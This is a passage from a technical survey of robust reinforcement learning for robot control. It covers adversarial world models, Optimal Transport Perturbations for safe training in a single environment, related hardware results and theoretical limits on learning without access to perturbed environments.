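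RFQI's worst case is not physically realistic, since no upright robot collapses beyond recovery within a single time step. In deterministic environments, such as the standard MuJoCo tasks, each action has only one next state, so the worst case is $(1-\rho)V(s')$ and the robust target is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. At $\rho=0.5$, the value that worked best on the hopper, $\gamma$ effectively falls from 0.99 to 0.495, and a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The learned $\eta$ only approximates this, and RFQI chooses among actions that resemble those in the dataset, which may make its policy less short-sighted. But its gains on the hopper probably don't come from accounting for stiffer joints.

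### World models that learn alongside the agent

If the agent can act in the nominal environment, it can fill gaps in the data as it learns. In *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) train one network to predict transitions and a second to alter those predictions so that the agent's return falls. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the second network from departing from the first. The second network leaves the first unchanged, so it can't make the first less accurate.

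For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$, shifting one by $\delta$ incurs a penalty of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A shift of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.5 if the model predicts with a spread of 0.01, but only 0.005 if the spread is 0.1. The adversary can therefore change a quantity most where the prediction is least certain. On the hopper, it made the torso rotate faster, slowed the thigh and leg joints and reduced forward speed. These difficulties all seem plausible, but the penalty doesn't require them to be consistent with one another.

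When Herremans and colleagues changed masses and friction at test time, their agents did better in most experiments than agents without the second network. Their agents' results often fell between those of non-robust agents and RARL. The researchers had expected this, because RARL's adversary can disturb the simulator itself during training. The comparison suggests that access to a simulator still has some value, though it included only three training runs per method.

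A model that predicts one step at a time takes its own predictions as input, so small errors accumulate. Foffano and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which generates a whole trajectory by gradually removing noise from random numbers. At each stage of noise removal, their method pushes the trajectory towards a lower return, in effect multiplying each trajectory's probability by $e^{-cR}$, where $R$ is the return. With $c=0.01$, the probability of a trajectory that returns 100 rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to that of one that returns 300. The agent trains on these trajectories, then collects new data in the nominal environment to update the diffusion model.

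The underlying objective is CVaR, so the adversary can make rare events more common, up to the limit described for EPOpt, but cannot add events to which the model assigns zero probability. This should rule out a jumping pole if the model has learned that poles never jump, and may rule out a slippery floor if all the data come from a rough one. The method's good results with changed friction and mass, described earlier, suggest that difficult trajectories in the nominal environment are similar enough to those in an altered one for the training to carry over.

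In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) combine two kinds of adversary. They use an ensemble of dynamics models and train more often on the models where the current policy does badly, without changing the models' predictions. A separate adversarial network steers individual trajectories towards bad outcomes, within a limit on how far they may diverge. The combined method outperformed robust baselines, including under dynamics outside the training distribution.

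Adversarial training can also improve the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a method that slightly changes recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the changed examples. This is meant to make the model reliable in states that planning may reach, without running the planner to find them. The method reduces the errors that an agent could exploit, but the changed examples stay close to recordings of one system, so they add no information about a system with different physics.

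### Planning for the worst after training

A trained agent that has a world model can also use it to become more robust without further training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves all the networks unchanged and adds a planning procedure that runs before every action.

1. Start from the trained policy's suggestion and generate alternative sequences of actions.
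2. Predict the outcome of each sequence with the learned model. After every predicted step, move the next state by up to a distance $r$ in the direction that most lowers its value.
3. Stop a prediction early if the networks in the model's ensemble disagree by more than a threshold $h$.
4. Shift the plan towards the sequences that still do well, repeat the process several times, and carry out the first action.

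The researchers trained ordinary agents on the hopper and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target. They then changed the hopper's torso mass and friction, and the arm's damping and gear ratio. Planning reduced the loss of performance in every case, including when two parameters changed at once. Ordinary planning, without the harmful shifts, already helped considerably on Reacher but often gave no benefit on the hopper, where the worst-case element was essential.

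The early stop in step 3 is also essential. Without it, the Reacher agent did worse than the original policy with no planning, because the planner exploited errors in the model. The distance $r$ limits the size of the disturbance but does not ensure that the disturbed state is physically possible. On the hopper, distances between 0.045 and 0.075 worked about equally well, but 0.12 lowered performance.

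The planner has no formal guarantee when it looks more than one step ahead, because it evaluates disturbed states with a critic trained in the undisturbed environment. Herremans and colleagues argue that this is often good enough, since a hopper about to fall has a low value in either environment. Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. On a fast graphics processor, each decision took 0.015 seconds for Reacher and 0.09 seconds for the hopper with 20-step predictions. The simulated hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, so planning would have to be about eleven times faster to control it in real time, even with 20-step predictions, and the settings listed for the robustness experiments use 40 steps.

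The trainer can choose $r$ after training, when more may be known about the real system. But the world model's data come from the nominal environment, mostly from states that the agent visited while learning. A hopper with a much heavier torso will probably reach states outside those data, where the networks disagree and the planner stops early. The agent then falls back towards its original policy, so the method may protect least against large changes to the robot.

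## Optimal Transport Perturbations: robust training in one unmodified environment

Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) trains an agent in one ordinary environment without a learned model. The learning algorithm shifts each recorded next state in a harmful direction before learning from it. Queeney and colleagues first posted the method in January 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. Herremans and colleagues later took their planner's uncertainty set from OTP, but their planner needs a learned model to predict each next state before shifting it.

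### The case against modified environments

Queeney and colleagues developed OTP in response to two groups of methods. The first group, which includes domain randomization, EPOpt, WR2L and Robust MPO, varies simulator parameters. These methods all assume "access to a simulated version of the real environment" and the ability to change its parameters. If the simulator is inaccurate or doesn't exist, the trainer may have to collect data on the real system. Like Pinto and colleagues, Queeney and colleagues are also concerned that the trainer may not know which differences to expect.

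Adversarial methods don't need a list of parameters, but their adversaries interfere while the agent collects data. In RARL the adversary pushes the robot, and in PR-MDP, one of WR2L's baselines, it sometimes replaces the agent's action. The resulting falls only use a little computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine they could damage the robot or injure someone.

### Learning from virtual transitions

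OTP is designed for tasks with a safety limit. Each step has a reward and also a safety cost, for example 1 if a joint moves too fast and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost must stay within a limit $B$. The robust version of the problem applies the worst case to both quantities:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)\le B,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost under transition model $P$. The two worst cases can differ. A robot might earn least on a slippery floor but strain its joints most on a rough one. OTP therefore trains one critic for reward and another for cost, and repeats four steps.

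1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment without interference. Store each state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, cost $c$ and next state $\hat s'$.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions. Train one small network to shift each $\hat s'$ towards states with a lower reward value, and another to shift it towards states with a higher expected cost. A budget limits the average size of the shifts.
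3. Train the reward critic on the target $r+\gamma V_r(s'_r)$ and the cost critic on $c+\gamma V_c(s'_c)$, where $s'_r$ and $s'_c$ are the two shifted states.
4. Update the policy with these critics, using an ordinary algorithm for safe reinforcement learning.

The shifted states are virtual, because the agent never visits them. After each action, it continues from the state that the environment produced. Robust MPO also changes only the learning target, but it gets its alternative next states by running other simulators, whereas OTP calculates them from the critics.

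### From transition models to shifted states

OTP's uncertainty set contains every transition model within a given transport cost of the nominal one. Transport cost generalizes the Wasserstein distance by letting the trainer choose the function $d(\hat s',s')$, the cost of moving one unit of probability from $\hat s'$ to $s'$. The function must be non-negative, lower semicontinuous (a mild continuity condition) and zero when $\hat s' = s'$. If every move between different states costs 1, the transport cost is the total variation distance used in RFQI.

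Searching directly through all the next-state distributions in this set would be impractical. Queeney and colleagues' main theorem replaces that search with a search for a function $g$ that moves each nominal next state to a shifted one:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[V_r(s')]\;=\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}[V_r(g(\hat s'))]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))]\le\epsilon.$$

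Here $\hat p$ is the nominal next-state distribution and $\epsilon$ is the budget at that state and action. The result for safety cost is the same, with maxima instead of minima. Computing the right-hand side requires only samples from $\hat p$, which the nominal environment supplies.

The theorem requires a rectangular set and two technical assumptions. First, the value functions must have finite averages under $\hat p$, with $V_r$ lower semicontinuous and $V_c$ upper semicontinuous. Continuous neural networks satisfy the semicontinuity conditions. Second, optimal transport plans must exist, and restricting next states to a closed and bounded region guarantees this.

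The proof shows that both searches have the same dual problem:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_{s'}\;V_r(s')+\lambda\,\big(d(\hat s',s')-\epsilon\big)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving probability. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the best shift for each next state can be found separately.

The proof's last step moves each next state to a single shifted state, but a transition model can also split the probability between two states. Suppose a deterministic step leads to a state worth 100, and all other states are also worth 100 except a fall, which is worth 0. Moving from the next state to the fall has a transport cost of 0.02, and the budget is 0.01. A permitted transition model can send the robot to the fall half of the time, which lowers the average value to 50. A single shifted state can't be the fall, because that would exceed the budget,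 so the right-hand side stays at 100. The stated assumptions allow this case, so the theorem needs a further condition, such as allowing $g$ to be random. Without it, the value computed from the shifted states can be too high close to a sudden failure.

### A two per cent shift

In their experiments, Queeney and colleagues measure a shift as a percentage of the change that the recorded step produced:

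$$d(\hat s',s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{s'_i-\hat s'_i}{\Delta_i}\Big)^2,\qquad \Delta_i=\hat s'_i-s_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates in the state and $\Delta_i$ is the recorded change in coordinate $i$. The perturbation network outputs a fraction $\delta_i$ for each coordinate, and the shifted coordinate is

$$s'_i=s_i+(\hat s'_i-s_i)(1+\delta_i).$$

The transport cost is then the average of the $\delta_i^2$. The experiments limited the mean cost over the stored transitions to $0.02^2=0.0004$, which allows shifts of about 2 per cent. They also capped each $\delta_i$ at 4 per cent in either direction.

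For example, suppose a pole is tipping over and the network raises both coordinates' changes by 2 per cent.

| | Before the step | Recorded next state | Shifted next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (radians) | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.1102 |
| Angular velocity (radians per second) | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.602 |

The average of $0.02^2$ and $0.02^2$ is 0.0004, so this shift uses exactly the average budget. If the reward is 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate is 80 for the recorded state and 79.9 for the shifted one, the target falls from 80.1 to about 80.0. The effect accumulates because the critic is trained on targets computed from its own estimates. If every shift lowers the next state's value by 0.1, the total reduction approaches $0.99\times0.1/(1-0.99)=9.9$.

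Percentages don't depend on whether a coordinate is in metres or radians per second, so they avoid the problem with units in WR2L's distance. They also rule out the jumping pole from WR2L's early experiments. If a pole is upright and motionless before and after a step, neither coordinate has changed, so no percentage shift can move it.

However, the permitted shifts are small compared with the changes in the tests, where the pole is up to 25 per cent longer than in training. A pole's angular acceleration is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so the longest pole's angular velocity would change about 20 per cent less per step. With two coordinates, this alone gives a transport cost of $0.2^2/2=0.02$, 50 times the budget. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't cover the longest poles, and any robustness to them is an experimental finding.

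### Five tasks with safety limits

Queeney and colleagues tested OTP on five simulated tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a public benchmark. After training, they varied one parameter of each robot over a range with the training value in the middle.

| Task | What counts as a violation | Parameter changed | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Cart outside a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
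| Walker walk and walker run | Any joint too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped walk and quadruped run | Joint angle outside a set range | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

An episode has 1,000 steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A policy counts as safe if it averages at most 100 violations per episode. The researchers trained five policies per method and task for a million steps each, then ran each policy for ten episodes in every test environment.

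All the methods used the same safe learner, which improves reward when the latest batch of data meets the safety limit and reduces safety cost when it doesn't. One comparison method, PR-MDP, used an adversary that intervenes in 10 or 5 per cent of steps to try to raise the safety cost. There were also two versions of domain randomization. One trained on the middle half of the test range, and the other varied the wrong parameter (the pole's mass for the cart-pole and ground friction for the other robots).

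The last comparison method, RAMU, also collects data in a single environment. It places a probability distribution over possible transition models and gives more weight to the harmful ones (Queeney and Benosman, 2023, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*). RAMU is less strict than OTP because it does not optimize for the single worst model.

The table gives results over all tasks and test environments. Reward and safety cost are relative to the standard safe learner, which scores 1.

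| Method | Safe cases | Reward | Safety cost | Needed while collecting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing extra |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | Nothing extra |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | Nothing extra |
| PR-MDP, 10% intervention | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |
| PR-MDP, 5% intervention | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
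| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |

OTP cut the average safety cost by about two thirds compared with standard safe learning. Its reward was usually lower in the nominal environment but 6 per cent higher on average across the tests. OTP also improved safety with a different safe update rule, raising the share of safe cases from 62 per cent to 92 per cent.

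PR-MDP with 10 per cent intervention was about as safe as OTP overall. It did better on the quadruped, where its policies had almost no violations after training, while OTP did better on the other three tasks. But during training, OTP had the lowest safety cost and PR-MDP had the highest, because PR-MDP's adversary caused violations as the agent learned. This directly supports keeping harmful changes out of data collection.

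Domain randomization gave the highest reward of any method when it varied the parameter that changed in the tests, but only 76 per cent of cases were safe. When it varied a different parameter, the share fell to 55 per cent. OTP was safe in more cases and doesn't require knowing in advance which parameter will change, although its 2 per cent setting may happen to suit these tests.

None of the comparison methods trained on the worst simulator parameters. Domain randomization optimizes the average, so an agent can offset violations in one setting with safe behaviour in another. Robust MPO's follow-up had already applied the worst case to safety costs, by branching from a state, and would have been the natural comparison. The results show that OTP can be safer than average-case training with a simulator, but not whether it can match worst-case training with the same simulator.

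### How independent of a simulator is it?

OTP doesn't need an adjustable simulator for training because it never changes the environment's parameters. But the nominal environment in these experiments was a simulator with deterministic dynamics, and the researchers altered it to create the tests. Queeney and colleagues leave robots that lack accurate simulators to future work.

The trainer still has to choose the budget and the function $d$, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A budget of 2 per cent does not obviously correspond to a payload in kilograms. An engineer who expects a load of up to 3 kilograms would need a model or measurements to work out how much that load changes each step. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) states that such methods fail when the size of the set or the distance measure is poorly calibrated.

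Tuning the budget by trial and error may again require a modifiable simulator. Herremans and colleagues tuned the distance in their planner by hand. They started at 0.01 and raised it until performance in the nominal environment collapsed, then made the planner stop its predictions earlier and tried again. They stopped when robustness no longer improved. A trainer can detect the collapse in the nominal environment alone, but measuring robustness requires environments that differ from it.

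Shifted states can also be physically impossible. In the pole example, the network could increase the change in angle by 2 per cent and reduce the change in angular velocity by 2 per cent, which is the kind of mismatch that WR2L's neural-network adversary produced. This inconsistency is slight, but a larger budget would allow larger ones. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the shifts can also be inconsistent from one step to the next.

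Some real changes are missing from the set. If a joint sticks during a recorded step, its recorded change is zero and the percentage cost doesn't let it move, so the virtual transitions can't include the same joint slipping under a heavier load. A trainer could choose a function $d$ that permits such movements, but that function might again allow the pole to jump. The trainer needs to know the machine to decide which shifts are plausible, even without ever specifying a mass or friction coefficient.

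Training on a real system has its own risks. A million steps at 50 actions per second would take about five and a half hours of continuous motion, not counting falls and resets. In simulation, OTP's policies met the safety limit in the nominal environment 98 per cent of the time during training, compared with 97 per cent for standard safe learning. But the limit allows 100 violations per episode, so a policy exactly at the limit would produce 100,000 violations over the 1,000 episodes of training. This may be acceptable if a violation means a joint moving slightly too fast, but not if it means hitting a person. Queeney and colleagues say that OTP doesn't address safe exploration, and suggest combining it with methods that correct dangerous actions.

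The closest hardware evidence concerns RAMU. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. RAMU's policies, trained with default settings, followed commands in only about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. OTP might have done better, and tuning might have helped RAMU. The experiment also tested transfer from a simulator, whereas the main attraction of single-environment methods is that they could train on the real robot. Still, RAMU had been safe in 80 per cent of the simulated cases in the OTP experiments, so good results on that benchmark don't ensure good results on hardware.

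### What knowledge of the parameters provides

The policies that As and colleagues trained with their own method, SPiDR, completed every trial on the same robot. SPiDR starts with domain randomization. At each step, it also runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state and action, measures the variance of the next states they predict, and adds a multiple of it to the safety cost. If three simulators predict speeds of 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22 after a step, the variance is 0.0004. If they predict 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, it is 0.16, 400 times as large. The policy learns to avoid situations like the second one, such as the moments before a stumble.

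OTP's networks can search for shifts that raise the safety cost, but one recorded next state doesn't show how strongly a different mass or friction would affect that moment. SPiDR instead uses plausible parameter ranges to determine which situations are uncertain.

SPiDR also met the safety limit on a small remote-controlled race car, while plain domain randomization broke the limit on both machines despite meeting it in simulation. Training with up to 32 simulators per step took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization, and eight were enough to keep three simulated robots within the limit. The trainer still has to choose how heavily to weight the disagreement. As and colleagues prove that a suitable weight guarantees safety if the mismatch with reality is bounded, but calculating that weight exactly would require data from the real system.

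A trainer who knows the parameters can also teach a policy to recognize them. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) did this for a later four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Queeney, the lead researcher on OTP, returned to an adjustable simulator for this work. During training, the policy receives a summary of the true friction, added mass, motor strength and errors in the joint angles. A second network learns to estimate that summary from the last 16 steps of movement, so the finished policy doesn't need the true values. The policy also trains against an adversary that pushes the robot. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the policy shifts towards the cautious behaviour it learned from the pushes.

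The table compares GRAM with the two methods it combines and with domain randomization. The simulation scores measure how well the robot followed speed commands, with a maximum of 1. In the hard trials, the real robot had to carry 9 kilograms, cross a slippery surface or walk from a ramp onto foam.

| Method | Familiar settings | Moderately different | Very different | Hard trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
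| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 15 of 15 |
| Adversarial pushes only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 12 of 15 |
| Estimated parameters only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 of 15 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 | Not tested |

Estimating the parameters worked best in familiar settings, where the policy could adapt to the robot's actual load instead of preparing for the worst one. Under very different conditions, it did much worse than adversarial training. With the main training range, which stopped at 3 kilograms of added mass, adversarial training coped better with a 9-kilogram load. When the researchers extended the range to 9 kilograms, the policy that estimated its load did best in simulation, and the adversarially trained policy was too cautious.

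OTP's critics and policy receive only the current state, and all the data come from one robot. Even a policy with memory could not learn to recognize a heavy load from those data, because they don't include one. But OTP's virtual transitions could replace the pushes GRAM uses to make its policy cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The GRAM paper suggests combining its design with other robust methods, though the estimation part would still need a simulator with adjustable parameters.

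## What theory says about learning without access to the perturbed environments

Optimal Transport Perturbations made policies safer without altering the training environment, but SPiDR and GRAM benefited from information about how the environment might change. Experiments can't settle whether a better algorithm would make that information unnecessary. An adjustable simulator lets a learner both change the physics and start from any chosen state, and several proofs address these two abilities separately. They show that for the uncertainty sets theorists usually study, a learner doesn't need to change the physics, but in general it does need some way to reach the states that matter.

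### Samples from any state

Many guarantees for robust reinforcement learning assume a generative model, which takes any state and action and returns a random next state from the nominal environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, distinguish a generative model from a simulator in the usual sense, a human-made environment that imitates the real one. A generative model need not offer any way to change mass or friction, but it does let the learner sample next states from states that no policy would reach.

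The learner draws the same number of next states for every state and action, estimates the nominal transition model from their frequencies, and solves the robust Bellman equation for that estimate. If the uncertainty set contains every model within a given distance of the nominal one, the learner can compute the worst case from the nominal probabilities alone, as in RFQI, without running a perturbed environment. With 1,000 states, five actions and 200 samples for each state-action pair, it needs a million samples.

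Two papers on long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) and *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still rely on a generative model. The first lists learning without a simulator as a natural next step.

### A state that training never reaches

Without a generative model, an agent has to reach a state before it can learn what to do there. Lu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can overcome this limitation in general. Their proof needs only two states and two actions, and the following example illustrates it with specific numbers.

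A robot is either upright or fallen. An episode has three steps, and the robot earns 1 point for each step that it begins upright. In training, an upright robot never falls. A fallen robot can push itself up with its left or right arm. One arm works 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but nobody knows which is which. The uncertainty set allows a total variation distance of 0.1, so after deployment the robot may fall with probability 0.1 at each step, and each arm may work 10 percentage points less often.

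With the better arm, the guaranteed return is

$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.8=2.79.$$

Here 1.9 is the worst-case return over the last two steps if the robot is still upright, and 0.8 is the return if it has fallen. With the other arm, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and the guarantee drops to 2.73.

The robot never falls in training, so the training data are the same whichever arm is better. Choosing an arm at random loses 0.03 points per episode on average, and any preference for one arm loses more if that arm is the wrong one. Theorists measure such losses by regret, the total shortfall from the best worst-case return over all episodes. Here the agent doesn't improve with more training, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Lu and colleagues used longer tasks built from this kind of example to show that the loss can also grow with the length of an episode.

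A generative model solves the problem without a slippery floor. The learner queries the model 100 times for each arm from the fallen state and sees about 90 successes with one arm and 30 with the other. An engineer with a physical robot could get the same data by laying the robot on the ground before some of the episodes. That would not work for a robot in mid-stumble at full speed, because nobody can set up that state by hand.

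Making falls possible but extremely rare in training doesn't help much either. Lu and colleagues consider a fall probability of $2^{-H}$ per step, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With $H=50$, the robot would fall roughly once in 20 trillion episodes. They also point out an error in an earlier proof that seemed to guarantee efficient learning whenever every state is reachable.

### When failure is final

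Lu and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the worst state is worth nothing whatever the agent does. Formally, if $V^*(s)$ is the best worst-case return from state $s$ over a whole episode, the assumption is

$$\min_s V^*(s)=0.$$

This condition is called vanishing minimal value, and the fail state in RFQI satisfies it. If a fallen robot can never get up, the choice of arm doesn't matter, so the robot misses nothing by never falling in training.

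The assumption works because it lets the learner rewrite the worst case. For any value function $V$ with a minimum of zero,

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V]\;=\;(1-\rho)\min_{p\,\le\,\hat p/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_p[V],$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal distribution of next states. The right-hand side includes only next states that can occur in training. In the RFQI example, an action led to states worth 100 and 60 with equal probability, and $\rho$ was 0.2. The state worth 60 can now have a probability of at most $0.5/0.8=0.625$, which gives an average of 75. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 60, as before.

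Their algorithm counts transitions in the nominal environment and adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried, so that the agent explores. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return after

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. At $\rho=0$ this is the usual requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning. With $H=100$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is ten times smaller, because an agent that may fail for good at any step has less of a future to plan for.

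Lu and colleagues apply the result to inventory control, where a large enough backlog triggers an emergency state from which the system can't return to normal operation. The assumption is false for a robot that can get up after a fall. A trainer could add an imaginary fail state anyway, and the guarantee would still be a valid lower bound. But the adversary would then choose the fail state over a fall from which the robot can recover, so training wouldn't reward the agent for learning which arm to use.

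### How rare is too rare

In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues replace the fail state with a condition on how often the agent visits each state. They divide the probability of visiting a state under the worst-case model by the probability under the nominal one, and take the largest ratio over all states, steps and policies. For the robot that never falls in training, this ratio is infinite, because the worst-case model reaches fallen states that the nominal one never does. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows in proportion to the ratio, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. In a test with six states and a fixed number of episodes, the learned policies got worse as the ratio rose.

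He et al. find the same difficulty when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) or chi-square divergence defines the uncertainty set. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) disagree in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, writing that rarely visited states do not affect these sets.

A small calculation supports He and colleagues. Suppose a robot reaches a hazard only if it drifts the wrong way 20 times in a row, with probability 1/4 each time, and is otherwise safe for the rest of the episode. At the hazard it has to choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which saves it. A KL set with a radius of $\log 4\approx1.39$, or a chi-square set with a radius of 3, lets the adversary make each drift certain. In the worst case the robot then always reaches the hazard, but in training it does so only about once in a trillion episodes. The KL bound of Ghosh and colleagues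 is consistent with such cases, since it contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$ for a ten-step episode. Their chi-square bound has no exponential factor, so it's hard to see how it could hold once the sequence of drifts is long enough.

### Sampling from inside the uncertainty set

If the nominal environment doesn't lead to the important states, the learner could also train in environments that do. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) formalizes this idea for several agents with different goals in one uncertain environment. The paper describes learning from the nominal environment alone as "inherently ill-posed".

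In their protocol, the learner submits an estimate of every state's value and then receives episodes from the transition model in the uncertainty set that is worst for that estimate. The algorithm combines both kinds of environment to learn about step $h$ of the task.

1. For the first $h-1$ steps, the agents act in the adversarial environment, which the algorithm selects with deliberately pessimistic value estimates.
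2. At step $h$, they act in the nominal environment and record the next state.
3. The algorithm uses these last steps to estimate the nominal transition model, then calculates the worst case from the estimate.

In the robot example, the adversarial environment knocks the robot over in about one episode in ten, and the nominal step that follows shows how well the chosen arm works. A thousand episodes would give about 100 falls, which is plenty to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one.

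This access removes the need to assume vanishing minimal value. Regret here measures how much an agent could gain by switching to another policy. Over $T$ rounds, it is at most about $H^2dA\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and an agent's action, and $A$ is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. Because $A$ counts only one agent's actions, it is 5 for ten agents with five actions each, even though they have almost ten million joint actions.

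Each round requires far more than one episode, though. Under the theorem's settings, running 1,000 rounds with two agents and ten steps would take about 20 billion sampled trajectories.

Someone also has to supply the adversarial environment. Gai and Shi cite robotics and autonomous driving, where researchers already design training around approximate worst cases by changing parameters or scenarios. But the theorem requires the exact worst model within a given total variation distance, for any value estimate the learner submits. A physical robot can't provide this. A simulator could come close by sometimes moving the robot straight into a bad state, which again requires control over the state more than over mass or friction.

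### Very large uncertainty sets

A trainer who doesn't know how far reality may differ from the simulator might choose a very large uncertainty set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of this choice for KL sets, again with a generative model.

Making an outcome of nominal probability $p$ certain uses up a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Once the radius $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can pick any possible next state at every step, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

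$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s':\,\hat p(s'\mid s,a)>0}\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Apart from whether an outcome is possible at all, probabilities no longer matter. The agent maximizes its return along the worst possible path.

For example, suppose a robot that takes a shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of slipping. It earns nothing if it slips and 100 otherwise. A detour always earns 10.

| Radius $\delta$ | Worst-case probability of slipping | Worst-case return of the shortcut |
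|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 92 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 23 |
| 4.61 or more | 1 | 0 |

The robust policy switches to the detour at a radius of about 3.8. If every route had some chance of a slip that earned no reward, all policies would tie at a large radius, as they did on the frictionless floor.

Learning the worst path takes on the order of $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, regardless of the accuracy required, because the learner only needs to learn which outcomes are possible. For an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent, 459 samples give a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Sets of moderate size can require many more samples, with a lower bound at $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ of about 270 times the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring constants and logarithms.

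A KL set of any size leaves out next states that have zero probability in the nominal environment. A robot that never falls in training therefore never falls in the KL worst case either, and the guarantee doesn't cover falls that only become possible after deployment. A total variation set includes those falls, but the robot can't learn from nominal data how to recover from them.

### From finite problems to neural networks

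The hardness result of Lu and colleagues also applies to neural networks, because it depends on the data, not the learner. A network can't distinguish two versions of a task that produce identical training data. But the result concerns performance on the worse of the two versions. A network may act sensibly in an unfamiliar state that resembles familiar ones, and a slightly heavier robot probably spends most of its time in such states. This may be why methods that use only the nominal environment do well in experiments despite having no general guarantee.

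The positive results carry over less easily. The bounds proved by Lu, He, Wang and their colleagues all grow with the number of states. The state of EPOpt's hopper has 12 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals would give a trillion states. Gai and Shi allow infinitely many states, but only if the nominal transitions and rewards are linear in features that the learner knows in advance. There is no obvious set of features that would make the transitions linear when a foot strikes the ground.

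In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) also criticize existing theory as mostly restricted to finite tables. They add that RNAC and EWoK, two robust algorithms with theoretical support, need several next states for each state and action, which an ordinary run of the environment doesn't supply. Their method limits the complexity of the policy network and trains on transition models sampled from a Wasserstein ball, without searching for the worst one. It outperformed RNAC on MuJoCo tasks, but its main theorem is about linear functions.

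*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* comes closest to covering neural networks that learn only from the nominal environment. Its regret bound doesn't grow with the number of states. However, it assumes that every transition in the worst case is also possible in training, so it doesn't cover a robot that can fall after deployment but never in training. The bound also depends on a complexity measure called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many times new data can still reveal a large error in the value estimates. The paper obtains tight rates for finite and linear problems. It is unknown whether the dimension is small for a deep network that controls a legged robot. It may be large, because worst-case values depend on dynamics that didn't generate the data and can be hard to approximate even where ordinary values are easy.
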